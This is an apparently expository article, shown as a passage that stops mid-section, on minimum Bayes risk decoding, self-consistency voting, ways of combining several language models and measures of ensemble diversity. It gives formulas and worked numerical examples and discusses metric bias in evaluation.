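# Ensemble diversity as a predictor of the gain from consensus decoding

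## Consensus decoding, ensembles and the ways of measuring a gain

Consensus decoding methods choose a language model's final output by drawing several outputs for the same input, comparing them, and returning the one that agrees best with the rest. These outputs usually come from one model, but they can come from several. An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs a system combines, and each model in it is a member.

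Running several models takes more compute than running one, so it would be useful to know beforehand whether the extra members will improve the result. A common guess is that members help more when they differ more, because if two models make different mistakes, the outputs they agree on are more likely to be right. Researchers have several measures of this difference, called diversity, and only some of them need correct answers. But two models can also differ because one is worse, and adding the worse model may make the result worse. Researchers also mean different things by "gain", and the same ensemble can show a gain or a loss depending on the comparison.

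### From one model to many outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the input and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, appends it, and repeats. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same output. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the output can differ between runs. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens.

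Drawing at random can be better than searching for the most probable output, because for long texts that output is rare and often poor. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives an example in which the leading token has probability 0.45 at every step. Taking it seven times in a row has probability 0.45⁷, about 0.0037, or one draw in 270 (the paper prints 0.0023, which is the value for 0.42). No other sequence is more probable, yet the model rarely produces this one. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time behaves the same way. Its most probable record of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which comes up about once in 38,000 tries, while a typical record has around ten tails. A text that is maximally predictable at every step also carries little information, and in practice it tends to be short, bland or repetitive.

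Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how thinly translation models spread their probability. They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. On held-out sentences, the distinct translations among those samples covered, on average, only 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability. The top translation held so little that they called it "essentially arbitrary", and earlier work had found that it was often the empty string. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word use, and did so better than the output of beam search, which approximates the most probable text by extending several promising beginnings at once. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts this diagnosis but emphasizes what causes bad top outputs, and leaves open whether searching for probable text can still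 be useful.

This does not make a single random sample a good output. Farinhas, de Souza and Martins (2023) found in *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* that ChatGPT's near-greedy translations scored higher than single samples in all eight translation directions they tested. Samples become useful when a system compares them with each other.

### The minimum Bayes risk rule

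Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is the general form of that comparison. It needs a utility function *u*, a score for how similar two outputs are. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, can serve as one, and so can BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's internal representations. For a set *H* of *N* sampled outputs, the rule is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in H} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in H} u(y, y')$$

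Minimum Bayes risk decoding scores each candidate *y* by its average similarity to the sampled outputs *y′* and picks the candidate with the highest score. The sampled outputs act as pseudo-references, standing in for the correct answer, which is unknown during decoding. The name comes from an older version of the same rule, which minimises expected loss ("risk") instead of maximising expected utility. According to the reference page *Minimum Bayes Risk*, speech recognition researchers used the rule first, and Kumar and Byrne introduced it to machine translation in 2004 to re-rank lists of candidate translations.

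We can work the rule by hand with three candidates, A, B and C. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between A and B, 0.3 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C.

| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.8 |

B wins with a total of 1.3. The table leaves out each candidate's similarity to itself, which would add 1 to every total without changing the ranking. The model's probabilities for A, B and C affect the sum only through how often each candidate is drawn. If two more draws were identical to C, the totals would be 1.7 for A, 2.3 for B and 2.8 for C, and C would win.

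So the rule finds the middle of what the model tends to produce, whether or not that is correct. Jinnai (2026), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, describes the winner as the output at the "center" of the samples and points out that if a model's outputs are systematically too short, the centre is too short as well. This is one reason to add a second model, whose samples may have different faults and can pull the centre away from the first model's faults.

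Candidates and pseudo-references can be different sets. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) argue in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that the pseudo-references should cover the model's whole range of outputs, while the candidates should come only from the better part of that range. With an ensemble, a system could, for instance, take its candidates from the strongest member alone and its pseudo-references from every member.

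Comparing *N* outputs with each other takes *N*² calls to the utility function, so 128 samples need 16,384. This is a serious amount of computation when the utility is itself a large neural network. Approximate algorithms reduce the growth to roughly *N* log *N*, but Jinnai notes that this is still far more computation than beam search needs.

### Exact match turns the rule into a vote

If the utility is 1 when two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise, a candidate's total is the number of samples that equal it. The rule then returns the most frequent output, so it is a plurality vote.

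*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method of this kind, self-consistency, for questions with short answers. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer many times, and the system discards the reasoning and returns the most common answer. Wang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but their formula selects the most common answer even if it has less than half the votes. If 40 samples split 15, 13 and 12 over three answers, the answer with 15 wins with 37.5% of the votes. With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the GSM8K benchmark of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Bertsch and colleagues later showed that self-consistency is exactly MBR decoding with an exact-match utility on the final answer.

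Voting for the most probable answer is consistent with the earlier argument against searching for the most probable output, because thousands of differently worded solutions can end in the same number. The vote adds them all up, so the top answer can hold a large share of the probability even when no single text does. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats the vote as an estimate of the model's distribution over answers, and reports that the vote's agreement with the model's top answer approaches 100% as samples accumulate. Once the two match, more samples from the same model cannot help, so the vote stays wrong if the top answer is wrong.

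Exact-match voting fails for long outputs because two translations of a paragraph are almost never identical, so each candidate would get only its own vote. With a graded similarity score, outputs that differ only by a comma still count toward each other's scores.

### Bringing in several models

In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) describe three ways of combining *M* models that each produce *n* samples. They report that the benefit increases with the diversity of the models' predictions.

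Pooling puts all *Mn* samples in one set and compares every sample with all the others. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is ordinary MBR decoding over a mixture of the models, as if the system picked a member at random before each draw. The mixture can be uneven, so a system can give a stronger member more weight or more samples.

Within-model scoring runs the MBR comparison separately inside each member's samples, then adds up the scores an output received from the different members. This is cheaper, and each member's comparisons can run in parallel. It also discards information. Suppose A and B in the worked example came from one model and C from another. The similarity of 0.5 between B and C, which decided the case, would never enter the calculation, and A and B would tie at 0.8. An output that only one member produced gets its score from that member alone, so under this reading a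 member whose samples closely resemble each other has an advantage, whether or not they are good. (The formula that Daheim and colleagues print sums over the whole pool and would equal pooling; their verbal description and their cost figure fit the within-model reading.)

Next-word averaging combines the models earlier, during generation. At every step, the system averages the members' probabilities for the next token and samples from the average, so the members produce each output jointly. The system then applies MBR decoding to the *n* outputs as if they came from a single model.

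Pooling and next-word averaging can rank texts differently. Suppose one model gives probability 0.9 to each of the two words in a phrase, and another gives 0.1 to each. Pooling gives the phrase probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, while next-word averaging gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Pooling averages the members' probabilities for the whole phrase, whereas next-word averaging can combine one member's first word with another's second.

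| Method | What it needs from each member | Utility comparisons | With 4 models, 10 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Finished outputs | (*M·n*)² | 1,600 |
| Within-model scoring | Finished outputs | *M·n*² | 400 |
| Next-word averaging | Token probabilities at every step | *n*² | 100 |

The method in the last row is less efficient than it looks, because all four models must run for every token of every output. They must also share a vocabulary for the averaging to make sense, and many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities. Only methods that use finished outputs are available for a mixed group of such models.

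### Gain compared with what?

There are three common baselines for judging an ensemble's score. The gain over the mean member is the ensemble's score minus the average score of its members. The gain over the best member is the ensemble's score minus that of its strongest member. The third baseline is a single model with the same budget, meaning one member that draws as many samples and makes as many comparisons as the whole ensemble.

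Suppose three models each vote over ten of their own samples and score 62, 70 and 78 on a test, while a vote over all thirty samples scores 75. The ensemble is 5 points above its members' mean score of 70 but 3 points below the best member. If the best member scores 80 when it votes over thirty samples of its own, the ensemble is 5 points behind a single model that uses about as much compute.

The mean member is the right baseline for someone who cannot tell the members apart and would otherwise pick one at random, while someone who already knows which model is strongest should compare against that one. The strongest model on the test itself is known only in hindsight, so a fair comparison picks it on other data. The budget-matched baseline is the one that isolates the effect of having different models, since drawing more samples usually helps a single model too. In the experiments of Daheim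 and colleagues, a single translation model went from 23.37 to 24.30 BLEU when its comparisons rose from 400 to 1,600.

The mean-member baseline can make diversity appear to help when the ensemble has got worse. Suppose a model that scores 32 replaces the one that scores 62, and the ensemble's score falls from 75 to 72. The mean member's score falls to 60, so the gain over the mean member rises from 5 to 12, while the gain over the best member falls from −3 to −6. The new model also disagrees with the others more often than the old one did, so disagreement and the gain over the mean member rise together.

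Matching budgets is also complicated, because methods that make the same number of comparisons can generate different amounts of text. With 1,600 comparisons, four pooled models can draw ten samples each, 40 in all, the same total as one model. Within-model scoring allows each of the four to draw twenty, which means generating twice as much text. Daheim and colleagues matched the number of comparisons when they combined models they had trained themselves. When they combined ready-made language models, they compared pooled ensembles using 400 or 900 comparisons with the average single model using 100, so figures from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

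Many papers, including one by Wang and colleagues, use another reference point, the greedy output of one model. A gain over greedy decoding combines the effect of consensus with any effect of having several models.

### Choosing and grading with the same metric

A further problem in translation and summarization is that outputs are usually graded with an automatic metric, and the utility function is often a metric of the same kind. MBR decoding picks the candidate that the utility function scores highest. If the function has a bias, such as scoring short sentences too highly, MBR decoding will pick outputs that benefit from it, and grading with the same metric will count the bias as quality.

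Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, named this effect metric bias. To test it, they drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and ran MBR decoding with each of twelve metrics as the utility. Every general-purpose metric gave its best score to the outputs chosen with that metric. Scores on related metrics were inflated too. Choosing outputs with MetricX, a neural metric that learns from human ratings, cut the MetricX error score from 1.58 under greedy decoding to 0.656. It also raised the score on XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, from 82.3 to 85.5, while sentence-level BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1.

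Kovacs and colleagues then asked human raters to mark errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Across all six, the average error score was 1.52 for greedy translations and 1.59 for the MetricX choices, so the large gain in metric scores did not appear in the human ratings. For Chinese to English, the MetricX choices were significantly worse. One explanation they offer is that such a utility compares candidates only with each other and never with the source text, so a fluent mistake that recurs in many samples gains support. However, ranking the samples by each of several metrics and taking the one with the best average rank lowered the error score to 1.27. This method is an ensemble of metrics applied to samples from a single model. Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR outputs chosen with one metric, but Kovacs and colleagues suspect that greedy translations have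 since become so good that there is little fluency left to gain. Each translation had only one rater and all came from one model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Choosing outputs with one metric and grading them with another is a useful precaution only if the two metrics are really unalike. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied the same problem, which they call metric interference. They found that it spreads to metrics correlated with the one used for choosing and distorts the relation between scores and human judgements. In their English-to-Chinese test, choosing with the neural metric COMET raised COMET from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21. In the same test, outputs chosen with COMET scored slightly below greedy decoding on BLEURT, a similar neural metric, and outputs chosen with BLEURT scored slightly below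 greedy decoding on COMET.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) cautions that the automatic rankings for WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, may favour systems that re-rank their outputs with MBR decoding or with quality-estimation metrics, which score a translation without a reference. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the later human evaluation, in which the system that had ranked first automatically in all but one language pair did considerably worse than the top-rated systems. That result alone does not show that re-ranking was the cause.

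The most careful designs combine several safeguards against inflated gains. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one metric only to select outputs, grades them with five others of different kinds, and adds human evaluation for English to Japanese. In speech recognition, Jinnai selected outputs with BLEU and graded them mainly by word error rate to avoid inflating the headline result.

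For ensembles, how much of the bias remains in the measured gain depends on the baseline. If a single model and an ensemble both use MBR decoding with the same utility and equally many candidates, much of the inflation should affect both scores and cancel. It does not cancel when the baseline uses greedy decoding or fewer samples. Daheim and colleagues used BERTScore as the utility in most of their experiments but BLEU on two translation datasets, IWSLT14 and afroMT, so their BLEU gains on those two need more caution than their other gains. Short-answer tasks largely avoid the problem because the vote counts only identical answers and the grader checks the winner against a known correct answer.

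## How disagreement between models is measured

Diversity measures compare the members of an ensemble on the same inputs. Some use only the outputs and measure how alike they are. Others also use the correct answers to measure whether members fail on the same questions, which matters more for consensus decoding because a mistake that several members share can win the vote. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, collected ten measures that use correct answers and noted that diversity had no strict definition. Many of the measures researchers now compute for language models come from that list or adapt it.

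### Comparing outputs without correct answers

Self-BLEU diversity suits long outputs such as translations. Daheim and colleagues decode each member greedily, compute the BLEU overlap between the members' outputs, and subtract the average from 100. For *M* members with outputs *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, this amounts to

$$D = 100 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{BLEU}(y_i, y_j)$$

If three members overlap pairwise by 60, 40 and 35 BLEU points, the average is 45 and the diversity is 100 − 45 = 55. Any difference in wording raises the score, whether two good translations use different synonyms or one member produces gibberish. The score also uses one greedy output per member, whereas MBR decoding usually compares sampled outputs, whose spread also depends on the temperature.

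An average over pairs becomes less sensitive as a set grows more varied. Suppose a large set of outputs falls into equally common groups, with similarity 1 inside a group and 0 between groups. The average dissimilarity is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling adds less. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles each time. It starts from a table *K* of the similarities between all *n* outputs, with 1 on the diagonal. Dividing the table by *n* and taking its eigenvalues λ gives *n* non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the variation spreads over separate directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

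$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, to *n*, when no two have anything in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) groups it with other measures that we can read as an effective number of distinct items. Two identical outputs and one unrelated output give eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a score of 1.89. The score is below 2 because the two groups differ in size.

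The similarity function must be symmetric and must keep the eigenvalues non-negative. Plain BLEU does not qualify because swapping the two texts can change it, so a common choice is to compare embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers. Neither the Vendi score nor self-BLEU diversity measures quality, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score beside a quality metric. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the Vendi score to several models' answers to the same prompts and used the models' average performance to measure quality.

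### Right and wrong answers in one table

With correct answers, the records of two models fill four cells. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | *a* = 60 | *b* = 20 |
| **A wrong** | *c* = 10 | *d* = 10 |

Of 100 questions, model A answers 80 correctly and model B answers 70. Both models are right on a share *a* of the questions (0.60), only A is right on *b* (0.20), only B is right on *c* (0.10), and neither is right on *d* (0.10). Four simple measures can be calculated from these shares. The name "strict diversity" for one of them comes from *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026).

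| Measure | Formula | What it counts | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | *b* + *c* | Questions on which exactly one model is right | 0.30 |
| Double-fault rate | *d* | Questions on which both models are wrong | 0.10 |
| Strict diversity | *b* + *c* + *d* | Questions that the models do not both answer correctly | 0.40 |
| Jaccard error overlap | *d* / (*b* + *c* + *d*) | Shared failures as a share of all questions that either model fails | 0.25 |

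More diversity means higher values of disagreement and strict diversity, but lower values of double-fault and Jaccard overlap. For ensembles of more than two members, researchers usually average each measure over all pairs.

The disagreement rate is the fraction of questions that exactly one of two models answers correctly. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, exactly one of models A and B is correct on 30 and both are wrong on ten. If they give different wrong answers to all ten, their answers differ on 40 questions, but their disagreement rate is still 0.30. The number of differing answers is a separate measure that can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

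### Error correlation and its adjusted form

The error correlation, written φ (phi), compares the table with what independent errors would produce. Write *p* for A's accuracy and *q* for B's, with *p* at least as large as *q*. Two independent models would both be right on a share *pq* of the questions, here 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A and B are both right on 0.60. Phi scales that excess by the spread of the two records:

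$$\varphi = \frac{a - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}} = \frac{0.04}{0.183} \approx 0.22$$

A value of 0 means independence, and 1 means identical right-or-wrong records. But two models with different accuracies cannot have identical records. The closest they can come is for A to be right wherever B is right, and then φ is only 0.76 for accuracies of 80% and 70%. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, therefore divides φ by its highest possible value for the pair. The square roots cancel, which leaves

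$$\varphi_{\mathrm{adj}} = \frac{a - pq}{q(1-p)} = \frac{0.04}{0.14} \approx 0.29$$

One minus adjusted phi is the number of A's missed questions that B answers correctly, divided by the number expected if their errors were independent. B is right on 10 of the 20 questions that A misses, and independent errors would make it right on 0.7 × 20 = 14. The ratio 10/14 is 0.71, or 1 − 0.29. Adjusted phi never exceeds 1, but its lowest possible value still depends on the two accuracies, so it isn't an ordinary correlation on a scale from −1 to 1. Ali uses it, together with the gap between the two accuracies, in a formula that forecasts the gain from voting.

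### Correcting agreement for chance

Another approach starts from the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Accurate models often match by chance. Two independent models with 90% accuracy match on 82% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy match on half. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, subtracts this chance level from the observed agreement and divides the difference by its maximum, which is one minus the chance level. A and B match on 0.70 of the questions against 0.62 by chance, so their error consistency is 0.08/0.38, or 0.21.

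Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two faults in this. Two models that always give different wrong answers count as fully consistent. The measure also discards the models' probabilities, so predictions of 49–51 and 51–49 on a two-option question look like opposites. Their replacement, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), keeps the form of the formula and changes its parts:

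$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement *c*_obs is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. For one question, it is the sum over the options of the product of the two models' probabilities, and CAPA averages this over the questions. This part needs no correct answers. The chance agreement *c*_exp does, because it uses each model's average probability on the correct option, *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂, and assumes that each model spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options:

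$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{\text{number of options} - 1}$$

If the questions have different numbers of options, the last fraction uses the average of 1/(options − 1). When a model's probabilities are unavailable, its chosen option gets probability 1.

Suppose the 100 questions have four options each. Chance agreement between A and B is then 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58. If A and B choose the same wrong option on all ten questions that both miss, observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.12/0.42 = 0.29. If they choose different wrong options every time, observed agreement is 0.60 and CAPA is 0.05. Error consistency is 0.21 in both cases. The difference matters for plurality voting because wrong votes add up only when they go to the same option.

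For free-form answers, the probability that two models give the same wrong answer by chance is close to zero, so Goel and colleagues keep only *pq* as the chance term and count identical answers. For groups of more than two models, they average the observed and the chance agreement over all pairs before applying the formula.

Goel and colleagues list error correlation (phi) among the measures that already adjust for accuracy, while Ali introduces adjusted phi because raw phi does not adjust enough. Both are partly right, because phi is 0 for independent models at any accuracy, but its maximum varies from one pair of models to another.

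### Measures on a whole pool

Focal diversity asks how often other members fail when a given member fails. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) takes each member in turn as the focal model, scores the group around it, and averages the scores. In Kim's version of the formula, *F* is the number of the *k* members that fail a question, and the averages run only over the questions that the focal model fails:

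$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{P_2}{P_1}, \qquad P_1 = \mathrm{avg}\left[\frac{F}{k}\right], \qquad P_2 = \mathrm{avg}\left[\frac{F(F-1)}{k(k-1)}\right]$$

Each model's score is 1 − *P*₂/*P*₁, calculated on the questions that model fails. *P*₁ is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the ensemble fails such a question, and *P*₂ is the probability that two randomly chosen members both fail it. For example, if A fails 20 questions and B fails half of those, *P*₁ is 0.75, *P*₂ is 0.50 and A's score is 0.33. If B fails 30 questions in total, the same calculation gives B a score of 0.50, and the focal diversity of the pair is the average of the two scores, 0.42. The score is 0 if the members always fail together and 1 if no two of them fail the same question. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the second case as maximum diversity.

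Kuncheva and Whitaker list a related measure, generalized diversity, which uses the same ratio but averages over all questions instead of one member's failures. For A and B it is 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 0.60, so values of the two measures are not interchangeable.

The co-failure rate is simpler. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes it as β:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{questions that every member gets wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

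β is the fraction of questions that every member gets wrong. A method that always returns some member's answer must also get those questions wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. An oracle, a hypothetical selector that is right whenever any member is right, reaches this limit exactly. For two models, β is the double-fault rate, and the oracle for A and B scores 0.90.

With three or more members, pairwise measures no longer determine β. Chen states this as a theorem, and we can check it with two pools of three models, each answering 100 questions. In pool X, all three models are right on 25 questions, and exactly one is right on the other 75, 25 for each model. In pool Y, all three are wrong on 25 questions, and exactly one is wrong on the other 75, again 25 for each model. Every model in both pools has 50% accuracy, and every pair has 25 questions in each cell of its right/wrong table,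 so every pairwise measure of right and wrong is the same in both pools. Yet the co-failure rate β is 0 in X and 0.25 in Y. A majority vote is right on 25 questions in X and 75 in Y, even though Y has the lower ceiling.

On 330 competition maths problems, Chen found that all 67 models in the pool failed together on 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model, fitted to the average pairwise correlation, predicted 2.1%. It requires the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how strongly two models' underlying tendencies to fail go together and averaged 0.78 here. Mistakenly using the average φ of 0.53, as Chen reports doing in an earlier version of the analysis, gives a prediction of 0.16%. A published "average error correlation" is therefore hard to interpret unless the type of correlation is clear.

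Adding a member can lower the co-failure rate but never raise it. Even a model that guesses at random on four-option questions will be right on about a quarter of those that every other member fails. This lowers β and raises the oracle's score, although a vote will rarely select the guesser's answer on those questions.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures a worse kind of failure, convergent failure, in which all members give the same wrong answer. It calculates how often this happens among the questions that every member fails, then corrects for chance. Convergent failure cannot be detected from the outputs, because a unanimous wrong answer looks like a unanimous right one.

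### How member accuracy enters the scores

The table for A and B connects these measures to accuracy. A is wrong on a share *c* + *d* of the questions and B on *b* + *d*. One minus the mean accuracy is the average of the two:

$$1 - \frac{p+q}{2} = \frac{(c+d)+(b+d)}{2} = d + \frac{b+c}{2}$$

So one minus mean accuracy equals the double-fault rate plus half the disagreement rate. For A and B, 0.25 = 0.10 + 0.15. Doubling both sides gives *b* + *c* + 2*d*, and taking away one *d* leaves strict diversity:

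$$b + c + d = 2\left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right) - d$$

Here 0.40 = 0.50 − 0.10. Averaging over pairs preserves both identities, so they hold for ensembles of any size.

Some diversity scores rise simply because an ensemble's members are weak. Strict diversity, for example, is twice the average error rate, minus a correction for shared failures. Kim computed it for every group of three models from pools of 30, 22 and 20 models, each tested on a different benchmark. Its rank correlation with the average error rate was 0.991, 0.988 and 0.967, so ranking ensembles from most to least diverse gave nearly the same order as ranking them from least to most accurate members.

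The disagreement rate has the same tendency, because it cannot exceed twice the average error rate. Two models with 95% accuracy can disagree on at most 10% of questions, while two with 60% accuracy can disagree on up to 80%. In Kim's data, the rank correlation between disagreement rate and mean accuracy was −0.93 and −0.92 on the two multiple-choice benchmarks and −0.55 on the free-form one. Jaccard overlap and focal diversity were less strongly correlated with accuracy, with correlations between −0.46 and 0.46.

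Adjusting for chance does not remove the problem completely. Suppose B now fails 20 of the 60 questions that both models used to answer correctly, and nothing else changes. The cells become 40, 40, 10 and 10.

| Measure | Original B | Weakened B | Apparent change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's accuracy | 0.70 | 0.50 | – |
| Disagreement rate | 0.30 | 0.50 | Up |
| Strict diversity | 0.40 | 0.60 | Up |
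| Double-fault rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | None |
| Jaccard error overlap | 0.25 | 0.17 | Up |
| Error correlation φ | 0.22 | 0.00 | Up |
| Adjusted phi | 0.29 | 0.00 | Up |
| CAPA (four options, same wrong answers) | 0.29 | 0.12 | Up |
| Focal diversity | 0.42 | 0.50 | Up |
| Oracle accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | – |

The weakened B adds no correct answers that the original B lacked, and it now votes against A on 40 questions that A gets right, up from 20. Every measure except the double-fault rate still indicates more diversity. Adjusted phi falls to 0 because a model with 50% accuracy should correctly answer only 10 of A's 20 failures by chance, and B answers exactly 10. Adjusted phi correctly describes the pattern of errors given the accuracies, but it doesn't show the accuracies themselves. Comparing only members of similar accuracy, or reporting each member's accuracy beside the diversity score,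 avoids this problem.

### What the classical measures predicted

Disagreement can also be identical in an ensemble that is always right and one that is always wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker give the example of three classifiers, two always right and one always wrong, so the majority vote is always right. If one of the good classifiers starts to fail every time, the vote is always wrong, yet a measure of how evenly the votes split stays at its maximum and the average pairwise disagreement rate stays at 0.67.

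Several of their ten measures give the same information on different scales. For *L* members, Kohavi and Wolpert's variance measure equals the average disagreement rate times (*L* − 1)/(2*L*). The interrater kappa equals one minus the disagreement rate divided by 2*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is mean accuracy. For A and B, kappa is 0.20.

They tested the ten measures in four experiments that moved from controlled data towards real classifiers. The first used simulated records for groups of three, five or nine classifiers. The classifiers in each group had nearly the same accuracy, about 0.6 or 0.7, and every pair was about equally dependent. Under these conditions, every measure closely tracked the majority vote's gain over the best member, with absolute rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99.

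The second experiment kept accuracy equal but let dependence vary between pairs. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on exactly 18 of 30 items. For most measures, the correlation with the vote's accuracy dropped to about 0.52, and the highest was 0.74. In one group, the errors were negatively correlated on average, which would count as very diverse on most measures. Yet the vote was right on only 17 items, one fewer than each member alone. Even so, each measure had a threshold above which the vote was always more accurate than the individual classifiers.

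In the third experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 groups of three real classifiers for breast cancer data, each using a different subset of ten measurements, and did not match the classifiers on accuracy. No diversity measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the vote's gain over the group's best classifier. The correlation for the double-fault rate was +0.18, so groups that failed together more often tended to gain slightly more. Kuncheva and Whitaker suggest that the correlations were weak partly because the gains were small.

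The last experiment used groups of nine classifiers, built in three ways on each of two datasets. Across the six settings, the average correlation between the diversity measures and the ensemble's accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.30. The double-fault rate and a measure of coincident failures had the highest correlations, but these were with accuracy rather than gain, and the double-fault rate contains part of the accuracy by construction. Shipp and Kuncheva had earlier found that only the double-fault rate and a measure of how much items vary in difficulty correlated reasonably with majority voting, and gave the same explanation.

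The fourth experiment also showed little relation between diversity and the members' average accuracy. This seems to conflict with Kim's results, but Kuncheva and Whitaker plotted a different measure there, Yule's *Q*, defined as (*ad* − *bc*)/(*ad* + *bc*). *Q* is 0 for independent models at any accuracy and 0.5 for A and B. Unlike disagreement, it is not tied to the error rate by an identity. They recommended *Q* because it is easy to interpret, and concluded that building diverse ensembles was a sound aim but that measuring diversity usefully was still an unsolved problem. All their classifiers were small and predate language models, but the contrast between the first experiment and the third still shows how much of a strong correlation can come from holding accuracy fixed and varying diversity over its full range.

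### Disagreement on a single question

These scores all describe an ensemble over a whole test set, but members can also disagree on a single input, which is usually a sign that the answer is uncertain. Daheim and colleagues used this disagreement to decide when a translation system should abstain. For each sentence, they added up the similarity scores among the sampled outputs, then kept only the sentences with the highest totals. The fewer sentences they kept, the better the remaining translations were. With random sampling, this worked even for a single model, although ensembles did better. It failed for a single model with beam search, probably because beam search outputs resemble each other on easy and hard sentences alike. For short answers, the members can vote and the ensemble can abstain when too few agree, for example by answering only if at least four of five members give the same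 answer.

Within one ensemble, the inputs on which members disagree most tend to have the worst outputs. But among the ensembles that Daheim and colleagues compared on the same data, those with higher self-BLEU diversity tended to produce better outputs. High disagreement on one sentence is a reason to distrust the output, but it isn't evidence that another model would improve it.

Diversity scores from different test sets are difficult to compare, because harder or more open-ended inputs make members disagree more and so raise every ensemble's score. If one ensemble scores 50 on news articles and another scores 40 on short dialogues, the difference may come entirely from the texts.

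## Theory: averaging scores and the bias–diversity identity

In Kuncheva and Whitaker's experiments, diversity was only weakly related to the gain from voting once the members differed in accuracy. When an ensemble instead averages its members' numerical outputs, its squared error is lower than the members' mean squared error by exactly the variance of their outputs. MBR decoding averages similarity scores, so this relation applies to it, with some complications.

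### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby used the relation in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994) to study groups of small neural networks that each predict a number. Suppose *M* members predict *v*₁ to *v*ₘ for a quantity whose true value is *t*, and the ensemble predicts their average *v̄*. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

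$$v_i - t = (v_i - \bar v) + (\bar v - t)$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(v_i - t)^2 = (v_i - \bar v)^2 + 2(v_i - \bar v)(\bar v - t) + (\bar v - t)^2$$

Now take the average over all members. The factor (*v̄* − *t*) is the same for every member, and the distances *v*ᵢ − *v̄* add up to zero because *v̄* is the average. So the middle term disappears, and rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

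$$\underbrace{(\bar v - t)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(v_i - t)^2}_{\text{average member error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(v_i - \bar v)^2}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

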